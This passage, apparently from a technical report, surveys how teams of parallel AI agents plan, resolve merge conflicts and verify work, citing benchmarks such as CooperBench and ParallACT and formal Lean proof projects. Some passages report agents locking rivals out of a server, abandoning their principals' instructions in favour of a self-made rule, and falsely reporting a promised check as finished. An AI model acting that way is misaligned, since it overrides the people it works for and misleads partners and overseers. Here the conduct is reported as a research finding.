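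Much of the benefit came from acting on failed checks. Without replanning, VeriMAP did worse than the lone agent on three of the five benchmarks. The choice of planner also affected the results. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the Olympiad problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it answered 64.6% of the news questions, while Sonnet 4 alone answered 84.4%.

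On BigCodeBench-Hard, the checks accepted a wrong result in 23.0% of tasks, compared with 71.6% for the general reviewer, but they rejected a correct result in 21.6%, which the reviewer never did. Testing the checks on a known correct answer would have revealed some of those wrong rejections. VeriMAP got 58.8% of the Olympiads problems wrong, and its checks accepted almost all of those answers. A planner that misunderstands a problem will probably write a check with the same misunderstanding.

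The VeriMAP experiment supports writing checks in advance, but it ran subtasks one after another, so it does not measure how much those checks would help agents working in parallel.

### A theorem as an exact interface

In formal mathematics the interface can be exact, because a proof that uses a theorem needs only the theorem's statement. Code that calls `find` may also depend on things the contract leaves out, such as how long a search takes. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a program manager who sets the architecture while people who may never have met "fill the holes".

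In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. A statement that ends in `sorry` is in effect a stub, and agents on Prove2Me build on these statements before anyone has proved them. Nobody can edit a statement after publication, so a later change cannot break a proof that depends on it.

An exact statement can still be false or about the wrong thing. Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. The leader of a Prove2Me project must therefore confirm each main statement before publication, and a moderator then reviews the project. Agreeing on intermediate results also stops agents from writing the same lemma in incompatible forms.

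Agents add the remaining statements without human review, so some errors appear only during the work. In the sensitivity conjecture project, one agent built a proof on a statement that another agent then disproved. The first agent published a new version with the missing boundary condition, which completed that branch of the proof.

### A textbook with 30,000 agents

Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, used the same kind of stub to translate a 500-page graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics into Lean. In their first design, tested on a short research paper, one agent wrote all the definitions and statements, then started and supervised a worker for each theorem. This worked for short papers and single chapters, but a whole book was too much for one agent's context.

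For the book, they also divided the writing of the stubs. "Sketcher" agents each took a section, such as a chapter, and wrote its definitions and statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs. One reviewer compared the statements with the book, and another checked the quality of the code. The project also had to compile before a sketcher's work could be merged into the shared version. "Prover" agents filled in the proofs only after that.

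30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 proved or defined all 340 target results in a week, at a cost of about $100,000. The reviews did not catch everything in advance, and agents later had to replace a placeholder definition with the real one and adapt the proofs that used it. They also wrote a lot of unnecessary material until new instructions prompted a clean-up. Some agents only tracked progress on the 340 targets, so that the others did not drift into side issues. The team had to relaunch the system several times, partly because its shared storage could not keep up when many agents copied the project at once.

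### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Anthropic reports that the Claude agents' failed early attempts to write the proof in Lean contributed about 7% of the final Lean proof, not counting generated boilerplate.

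In the successful run, the agents chose their work from Prove2Me's shared graph. Because the platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, an agent could work on one theorem without recompiling everything that used it. Every statement had a description in ordinary language, so agents could search for an existing result instead of proving it again. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon, but contributed no other mathematics.

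The agents wrote thousands of new interfaces as they went, so the checks had to continue throughout the run. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. According to Anthropic's timeline, this caught several false statements early. At 10:10 a.m. on day 9, an agent found a false statement, and by 12:54 p.m. the team had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it.

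A single review was not always enough. On the last day, a reviewer accepted a false lemma after arguing that one case would work instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to write a proof. That evening, the same kind of objection exposed a different mistake, where a reviewer had wrongly cancelled a multiplication. Cancelling is not always valid because different numbers can give the same result when multiplied by the same factor. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2.

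The team finished on 17 August, after using about six billion output tokens. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines, many of them redundant. Because agents proved each theorem in isolation, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Self-contained parts let the agents work at the same time, but they also made the proof hard to read and maintain.

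### The same theorem with general tools

In November 2026, Anthropic published a second run, which didn't use Prove2Me or have a researcher directing the work. Martin describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

Each agent had its own virtual machine and its own Git branch, along with Lean and its standard mathematical library. A shared database replaced the platform's record of the project. Agents used it to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. When an agent submitted a proof to the main version, a grader checked it. The lead had instructions to divide the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers had instructions to ask if a task was unclear. The harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining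 time.

Before the work began, Anthropic gave the agents 60 exact statements (the theorem and 59 milestones) and all the definitions they used. The agents also had a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 proved lemmas from the August run. They still had to find the steps between the milestones, but they did not have to invent the main interfaces or discover which ones were false.

The run shows that a capable team can coordinate without software designed for mathematics. It leaves open how much preparation the team could have skipped, because the model, the number of agents and the starting material all changed at once. The team still had a shared record of tasks, separate workspaces and an automatic check of each result, but general tools provided them instead of Prove2Me. A database and Git could do much the same for an ordinary software project, but somebody would have to write interfaces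 and tests as dependable as the 60 statements.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check saves time on average if *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that it finds a real fault, *L* is the working time that fault would waste later, and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose building and testing the stubs for the contact list takes 4 minutes, and a mismatch would take 15 minutes to repair later. The check is worthwhile if it finds a mismatch in more than 4 of 15 projects, or about 27%. If 20 workers relied on the same faulty definition and each lost 15 minutes, the fault would waste 300 minutes of work, and a 1.4% chance of finding it would be enough to justify the check.

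A small task therefore often does not justify the full list. On the school word problems, VeriMAP's planner wrote about eight checks per problem, but accuracy was less than 2 points higher than with a lone agent. Xu and colleagues found that extra verification added little on such easy problems. On HumanEval, o3 alone solved 95.5% of the tasks, while VeriMAP with o3 as planner solved 89.0%, perhaps because planning a short function is harder than writing it.

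Human checking is the most expensive kind, so Prove2Me limits it to the statements that define the project. One of its teams translated a textbook on bandit algorithms, a branch of decision theory, into 151,000 lines of Lean using six agents and two subscriptions costing about $400. The earlier combinatorics project produced 130,000 lines for about $100,000. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the difference as the platform's savings, since the later team had stronger models and paid a flat subscription price instead of per-token fees.

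Any team can add up the time limits and look for parts without an owner, since both checks take seconds. A second agent's review or a hand-made reference answer takes more work, and makes most sense for parts that several workers will build on.

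## How do agents working at the same time come into conflict, and how is it settled?

Two agents can change something they both need, even when the plan is sound and the interfaces have been checked. Sometimes the software that combines their work reports the conflict immediately. In other cases, nobody notices until someone runs the finished program, or until two people find that their agents have been undoing each other's work.

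### Changes to the same lines

Git, a widely used version-control program, combines two agents' versions of a file by comparing each with the version they both started from. If only one agent changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both changed it in different ways, there is a textual conflict, and Git stops and marks the passage for somebody to resolve.

Mediratta and colleagues give an example from Ansible, a program for configuring computers. Its function `isidentifier` checks whether text is a valid variable name. One developer wanted it to reject accented letters and reserved words such as `None`. Another wanted an option to accept names joined by dots, such as `foo.bar`. The first developer's agent rewrote the body of the function, while the second's added the option to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but Git reported a conflict. The joint solution is short because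 the function only has to split the text at the dots and apply the new rules to each piece.

Git can report a conflict only if it has two versions to compare. Agents that share one folder overwrite each other's files, which leaves only one version. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Codex's orchestrator wrote and built a Rust version of a program called Clipper. A worker then replaced the main source file and the build settings with a different layout. The orchestrator noticed and had to reconcile the two designs before the program passed its test. Such uncoordinated writing accounts for 213 of the 804 coordination failures in their study.

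### Changes that merge cleanly but do not work together

In the contact-list program, `last_call` is the length of the last call in seconds. Suppose one agent changes the unit to minutes and updates all the existing code that uses the number. Meanwhile, another agent writes a new report of calls longer than ten minutes, using the condition `last_call > 600`. The changes are in different files, so Git merges them without a warning, and the report lists only calls longer than ten hours. This is a semantic conflict, which Git cannot detect because it compares the text of the code, not its meaning.

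Two changes can conflict both in their text and in what they do. Mediratta and colleagues describe a case in Vuls, a program that looks for security flaws. One agent was asked to make Vuls recognise a type of network switch and output a standard identifier for its hardware. A second agent was asked to make it choose the software identifiers according to the hardware. The second agent had no information about the first request, so it also wrote code to produce the hardware identifier. Git reported the overlapping lines, but keeping both passages would have listed the hardware twice.

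### Changes to a shared environment

Agents with separate copies of the project may still share a machine. When Claude Code had to rebuild clog-cli, a command-line program, one worker tested Markdown output and another tested JSON output, both using the temporary folder `/tmp/t1`. According to Li and colleagues, the Markdown worker deleted the folder and recreated it with its own test data. The JSON worker then did the same, and the Markdown worker carried on testing with the wrong data. In another run, a worker replaced the machine's Git program, and later commands used the altered version. Li and colleagues report 54 failures of this kind.

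Version control offers no protection here, because the folder and the Git program are outside the project. Agents can also compete for a resource without altering it. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents had to get jobs through a system that had limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

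### Aims that cannot all be met

The two Ansible requests only seemed incompatible, since one function could satisfy both developers. Anthropic's August 2026 study also includes an experiment in which no single solution could satisfy every request. Three copies of a model were each told to translate the same Python server program into a different language. They had four hours, and none of them knew at first that the others existed.

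The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out of the server or when all but one gave up. In other runs, the agents recognised that they had conflicting orders and agreed on a truce, sometimes asking a human to intervene. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, while most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

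Agents can settle a conflict without giving all their principals what they wanted. In several runs, the three Mythos 5 agents came up with their own rule, which was to test which language made the program fastest, and the two that lost abandoned their instructions.

### CooperBench: compatible features in the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well two agents avoid conflicts when their aims are compatible. In each of its 652 tasks, drawn from 12 open-source libraries, two agents add different features to the same version of a program. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features, so the features can always work together. But the separate solutions for these features conflict in 77.3% of tasks, because the features touch the same code.

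Each agent works on its own copy, sees only its own feature and can message the other at any time. At the end, Git merges the two sets of changes, and a small language model repairs trivial conflicts such as different indentation. The pair succeeds if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that wrote both features. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents can put more effort into coordination when the features are easy. On the hardest tasks, the single agent often fails too, so the gap is smaller.

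In a small test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each agent adds another feature that has to work, but this drop is steeper than it would be if features succeeded or failed independently. In that case, 68.6% for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four.

### Why messages did not raise success

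The paired agents used up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messaging clearly reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not significantly change the success rate.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they write. To avoid a merge conflict, two agents only need to agree on who edits which lines. Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. Pairs without conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. The difference between early planners and the others appeared in seven of eight groups of tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests it wasn't just because early planners had easier tasks.

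Agents can agree on which lines each will edit and still write incompatible code. In one run, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Git merged their changes, but the program failed its tests. Better messages about line numbers can therefore prevent a conflict that Git would report while leaving one that it can't detect.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find out why the agents had not coordinated. They identified three causes:

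- **Wrong expectations (42%).** One agent explains what it is doing, but the other works as if that code will not exist. In one run, an agent announced where it would insert a set of global filters, and its partner went ahead without allowing for them.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it was finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had relied on the promise and could not see the other copy.
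- **Poor messages (26%).** An agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer, so both continued on their own assumptions. Other messages were repetitive, vague or false.

The researchers suspect that training contributes to the wrong expectations. A model that has learned to check claims before relying on them cannot check what is in a partner's separate copy. Hao Zhu, one of the researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that models "are trained not to use language in a social manner". Neither explanation comes from an experiment that changed the training.

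In the successful runs, agents made agreements that left little to interpret. They confirmed with each other how to divide the work, named exact line ranges, or offered a choice between two complete plans. An agent can also paste a function's first line into its message, so its partner has the exact name and inputs without seeing the sender's copy of the code.

### Later CooperBench results

The gap between pairs and lone agents has since become much smaller. A May 2026 report on the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), compares four arrangements:

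| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents with shared Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Team with a lead, a shared task list and a scratchpad | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| The same team without its coordination protocol | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

The lone agent's 56% success rate is only slightly better than that of the best lone agents in January, while the pairs' success rate has doubled. The pairs' improvement therefore probably comes more from coordination than from coding ability. Shared Git may explain part of it, because agents can look at each other's changes. The team with a lead did better than one agent, but its protocol did not help.

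In *Relic* (2026), two agents each own one feature and neither is in charge. They passed 79.1% of the 469 feature pairs left after broken ones were removed, compared with 74.4% for the best published team with a lead agent. A smaller test used Claude Opus 4.6 for every arrangement. Of 47 feature pairs, one agent completed 26, two ordinary peers completed 13, and Relic's two agents completed 28. The difference between Relic and the single agent is too small to mean much, but Relic's advantage over the ordinary peers shows that the January result was not a limit on what two agents can do.

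### ParallACT: requests from different people

CooperBench's agents know that they are teammates, but Mediratta and colleagues built ParallACT to test agents that work for different people and may not know about each other. ParallACT has 155 pairs of requests for real open-source programs. One request in each pair comes from an existing benchmark, and the researchers or a model wrote the other.

In the 70 complementary pairs, the two parts have to share an interface, as in the Vuls example. In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code in incompatible ways, as in the Ansible example. The researchers kept a contradictory pair only if a joint solution existed and simple ways of combining two correct separate solutions failed. The results therefore measure how well agents handle conflicts, not how often conflicts occur in ordinary projects.

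Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. The last column shows token use on the contradictory pairs, relative to a single agent given both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Each knows that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
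| They can also exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| They must announce and reconcile each change | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
| The same, with a separate inbox for each agent | 32% | 77% | 2.23 |
| They exchange messages and see both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| One works after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| They alternate for four turns | 50% | 80% | 1.88 |

Three open-weight models, each run in two coding products, had similar difficulty. Their average fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

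Most of the drop in success came from combining the agents' work. In 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination passed both sets. Even when parallel agents had the official tests for their own requests, they passed 38% of the contradictory pairs, while a lone agent with all the tests passed 98%. In 53% of the failures on complementary pairs, the code merged without a conflict but then failed because the two halves used different names, function inputs or data formats.

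Knowing about the other agent made no significant difference. Messages had little effect, partly because about a third were never read and fewer than a quarter reached an agent before its first edit. Their content was better than in CooperBench. Most conversations concerned the right code, and agents reached a concrete agreement in 59% of those about contradictory requests. Some of these agreements still failed because the agents made needless changes to variable names, quotation marks or import order, which caused new textual conflicts. Getting messages read sooner is not enough, since CooperBench's harness already put each message into the recipient's next prompt.

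The agents did much better when each could also see the other's request. In 85% of the contradictory conversations they then assigned the disputed code to one agent, and merge conflicts fell from 67% to 18% of runs. Runs with an agreed owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. Sharing requests therefore helps a pair of agents more than a message channel alone, but it becomes difficult with thousands of requests. In 15% of conversations, one agent also ended up doing all the work while the other withdrew.

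Taking turns worked almost as well and used less than half as many tokens, because the second agent started from the first one's finished code. But the second agent has to wait, and a hundredth agent would have to wait for 99 others. Agents also sometimes deleted their predecessor's work. In 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs, the next agent removed at least half of the lines the previous agent had just added.

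When agents could see who had made earlier changes, the share of hand-offs with such deletions rose from 15% to 30%. Mediratta and colleagues had expected this information to make agents more careful. Judging by the records, agents seem to have mistaken the other agent's edits for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same lines as existing behaviour and built on them. A history of changes probably needs to include the reason for each one.

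### What each remedy can detect

| Remedy | Same lines | Clean merge, broken program | Shared environment | Incompatible aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner per file | Prevents | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Separate copies with tested merges | Detects | Detects if a test covers it | Misses anything outside the copies | Shows a failure if both requests have tests |
| Merge queue | Detects | Detects if a test covers it | Misses | Shows a failure if both requests have tests |
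| Locks | Prevents if agents respect them | Misses | Prevents if the resource has a lock | May reveal two claims to the same thing |
| Shared editing | Keeps both edits without a warning | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Arbiter | Can resolve | Can detect with both requests and tests | Detects only with a record of who changed what | Can recognise, but has no authority to choose |
| Question to the principals | Rarely worth their time | Helps if the intended meaning is unclear | Rarely worth their time | Settles |

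### One owner per file

Giving each file a single owner is the remedy that takes the least effort, because the orchestrator only has to write a name beside each file. Agents may also start dividing files this way without being told to. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and measured how many of their proposed changes were merged into the shared version. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged. The agents abandoned many proposals that conflicted with each other.

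Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their proposed changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that merged most of its changes while also working on shared files. All the games the agents built were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for people. The agents had reduced their conflicts, but their parts still didn't combine into a good game. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

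File ownership alone does not prevent errors like the change from seconds to minutes, because both agents could have kept to their own files and still broken the report. Preventing such errors requires a written contract that specifies units and a test that runs both parts. Ownership also causes delays, because an agent that finds a mistake in another agent's file has to wait for the owner to fix it.

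### Separate copies and a merge queue

Geng and Neubig's system, CAID, gives each worker its own copy of the project. Before submitting its work, a worker runs the tests that involve the files it changed and fixes any failures. The orchestrator then tries to merge the work into the main version. If Git reports a conflict, the worker that submitted the change has to copy the latest main version into its own folder, resolve the conflict there and submit again. That worker still has its own change in context, so it can probably resolve the conflict better than an orchestrator reading both versions for the first time.

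To test whether separate copies matter, they also ran the system with one shared folder and told the workers to keep out of each other's files. These are the average scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Task | One agent | Team in a shared folder | Team with separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python libraries | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Reproducing research papers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

The instruction was clearer for the libraries, which came with a file structure. On the research papers, the team in a shared folder did worse than one agent. Separate copies raised the score, but the team cost about twice as much as one agent and took 15% longer.

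Testing a change in the worker's own copy can still miss a semantic conflict, because another change may have reached the main version in the meantime. A merge queue adds changes one at a time and tests each on top of all the earlier ones. If the change from seconds to minutes goes first, the new report then has to pass its tests with the new storage code. The queue detects the conflict only if someone has written a test that exposes it, such as one that saves an 11-minute call and expects to find it in the report.

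The main drawback of a queue is waiting. If the tests take 6 minutes and changes are tested one at a time, 20 changes that arrive together need two hours. More thorough checking makes the wait longer. On eight Python libraries, Geng and Neubig compared having workers check their own code with having an orchestrator also review every round. The added review raised the score from 55.1% to 60.2%, but the average time rose from 37 to 61 minutes.

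### Locks and shared editing

A lock lets an agent claim a file before editing it, and the harness refuses any other claim until the first agent releases the file. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, calculate how often agents would collide without one. If *N* agents each pick one of *K* files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is:

1 − (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

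With five files, this gives 20% for two agents and 81% for four. The real figures are probably higher, because copies of a model tend to make the same choice. When 30 of Anthropic's game-building agents started at the same time, 18 created a Git branch (a separate line of changes) named `mvp-game-loop`.

Written announcements are a poor substitute for a lock. In one of Cho and Lee's runs, two agents announced which files they were claiming at the same moment, neither noticed the overlap, and the program passed no tests. All seven runs with a tool that refuses a second claim on the same file succeeded. Only two runs used announcements, however, so the comparison is weak.

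AgentRoom's locks are advisory, so an agent can still write to a file that another has claimed. In one run, an agent corrected a routing error in its partner's file this way. A strict lock would have blocked the repair. Strict locks can also leave two agents waiting forever for each other's files unless the claims expire. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a compromise in which agents declare what they intend to change, the system enforces the declaration, and an agent can ask to extend it. Its larger test, on 30 CooperBench pairs, was still being planned when the design appeared.

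AgentRoom combines its locks with a shared editing structure called a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT). The structure tracks every inserted character, so all copies end up with the same text whatever order the edits arrive in. This prevents lost edits, but if two agents insert incompatible versions of a function in the same place, both stay in the file and the program fails to build. CodeCRDT, an earlier system that relies on shared editing without explicit claims, had a semantic conflict rate of 5–10%.

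Cho and Lee compared several arrangements of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on one task, a server for financial accounts. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate copies, keeping the later version of each file | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents with shared editing only | 0.575 | 11 |
| The same with instructions to cooperate | 0.588 | 7 |
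| The same with claims, messages and status reports | 0.669 | 14 |

The full system did clearly better than the two separate copies. But the separate copies were combined very crudely, with one agent's main server file silently replacing the other's, so the result isn't evidence against merging separate copies with Git and testing them. The difference in score between instructions and claims and messages could also be due to chance, because there were so few runs. Adding agents lowered the score, to 0.553 with three and 0.489 with four.

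A lock can protect more than files. The two clog-cli workers could have locked `/tmp/t1` before using it, but giving each worker its own temporary folder would have been simpler and let both continue.

### An arbiter, or the people who asked

An arbiter is an agent that decides between conflicting changes, and its performance depends on the information it has. Mediratta and colleagues tested a merging model that was trained for CooperBench and receives the conflicting edits. For Opus 4.8 agents unaware of each other, 10% of contradictory pairs passed when the harness applied both sets of edits, 14% with a Git merge and 16% with the merging model. The merging model helped the open-weight models more, raising their average from 9% with Git to 19%.

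A single agent with both requests solved 62% of the same pairs, which suggests that an arbiter should also receive both requests and be able to run the tests. The arbiter would then repeat much of the work, so it makes sense to call on it only after a merge or a test has failed. In a team with one principal, the orchestrator already has the whole request and can act as the arbiter.

No arbiter can reconcile contradictory requests. Suppose one developer wants the contact list to erase deleted contacts immediately, and another wants to keep them for 30 days. An agent can recognise that no program can do both, but choosing one would overrule someone that it or another agent works for. The agent should leave the deletion code unchanged, continue with other work, and send both developers the two requests and the possible solutions, such as a setting that lets each user choose.

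People answer more slowly than agents work, so asking them to decide suits the few conflicts in which no version can satisfy everyone. Asking before the work starts wastes the least effort. In Anthropic's translation experiment, a shared list of current requests would have shown three different target languages for one server before any agent had translated a line.

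## How can the parts and the combined result be verified?

Suppose an orchestrator divides a task into 20 parts, and each worker gets its part right 95% of the time. If an error in one part has nothing to do with errors in the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or only 36%. Now suppose a check catches 80% of the errors, and a worker whose part fails the check tries once more. A part ends up right if the first attempt succeeds, or if the check catches a bad first attempt and the second one succeeds:

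0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

The chance that all 20 parts are right is then 0.988²⁰, or 79%.

This calculation assumes that the check never rejects correct work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If every worker repeated its mistake, the figure would stay at 36%, although the team would know about most of the faulty parts. The calculation also covers only the 20 individual parts, which may all be correct and still combine into an incorrect result.

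The most important assumption is that errors are independent. When workers copy the same faulty definition, their errors cluster, so more runs than expected have no errors and the others have many. Errors that a worker shares with its checker do more harm. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors in general, but only 40% of those the worker makes, because both run on the same model. The chance that all 20 parts are correct then falls from 79% to 53%.

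### What each method catches and misses

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run the program on chosen inputs | Wrong results for those inputs | Faults that only other inputs trigger |
| Static checks examine code without running it | Missing functions, wrong types of data | Correct types with the wrong meaning, such as minutes instead of seconds |
| Another agent reviews the work | Forgotten requirements, faults that no test covers | Errors that the reviewer's model also tends to make |
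| Several agents answer and the most common answer wins | Random slips | Mistakes that most of the agents share |
| A program checks a formal proof | Any gap in the proof of the exact statement | A statement that does not mean what its author intended |

If `find` in the contact-list program fails for 1% of names, 100 tests with random names have a 63% chance of exposing the fault, and 300 tests have a 95% chance. But the tests an agent writes are not random, and may leave out the same accented letters that it forgot to handle in `find`.

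A static check can establish a claim for every input, but the claim is narrower. Similarly, a program can confirm that every figure in a research report has a source, but a reviewer has to judge whether the source supports the figure.

### Reviewers that reject correct work

A reviewer can accept faulty work or reject correct work. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) measured both kinds of error in reviews of code written in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Twelve models read one module at a time with its specification and judged, without running the code, whether the module was correct. Each of the 114 designs had a correct version and a faulty one, and most of the faults were real mistakes by code-writing models.

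Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. The models differed much more in how often they rejected correct modules, from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. Some models misapplied the rules of Verilog, and others invented requirements that were not in the specification. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models also tend to reject correct code in ordinary software.

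False rejections waste time and lower the chance of success. If the check in the 20-part example also rejected 30% of the correct parts, the chance of success would fall from 79% to 59%, because every needless retry could introduce a mistake. An orchestrator can avoid many false rejections by asking the reviewer for an input on which the code fails, and testing that input before sending the code back.

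Reviewers can also be more accurate when they give their reasons before their verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it had to trace the logic and explain its reasons first. Across the three models that benefited from this change, telling them to trace the logic did not help if they still gave the verdict first. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* also warns that elaborate prompts can lead models to criticise correct code more.

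Tests with artificial errors may overstate how well models find real ones. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real fault and one that a program had inserted by changing a single operator. The models missed the real faults 28 times out of 504 and the artificial ones 9 times out of 504.

Reviewers miss far more errors when they have to find several in longer work. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%.

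This result supports using a different model, but the other model may just have been a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model in the experiment, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work. The study was small, and even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

### Errors that models share

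Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers both accept something false. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the rates at which each does so, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated:

chance that both are wrong = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

If one reviewer misses 10% of faults and another misses 5%, they both miss 0.5% when their errors are independent. If the first reviewer misses every fault that the second one misses, they both miss 5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they both miss about 2.5%.

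Choosing models from different developers may reduce this figure less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (9.8%), and with another kind of probe it was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%). It is therefore probably better to choose a reviewer for its accuracy than for having a different developer.

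Adding more reviewers runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it contradicts it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.391)

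For nine judges, the result is about 2.2, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings.

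Shared errors also occur on questions with clearer answers. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

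Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. An orchestrator asks two reviewers, in separate questions, whether a claim and its opposite are true, for example "`find` returns every match" and "`find` leaves out some matches". Only one can be true, so if the two reviewers each accept both, they have made the same mistake. The test cannot detect the error when both reviewers consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

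### Voting on a million small steps

Voting works much better when errors are random. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system, MAKER, for such a case, the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg to spare, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that got 99.9% of them right would still make about a thousand mistakes.

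MAKER starts a new agent for every move. Each agent receives the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system collects answers to the same step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the right answer wins with probability:

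1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance that the whole task succeeds. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (*k*) | If 99% of votes are right | If 99.9% of votes are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | Almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
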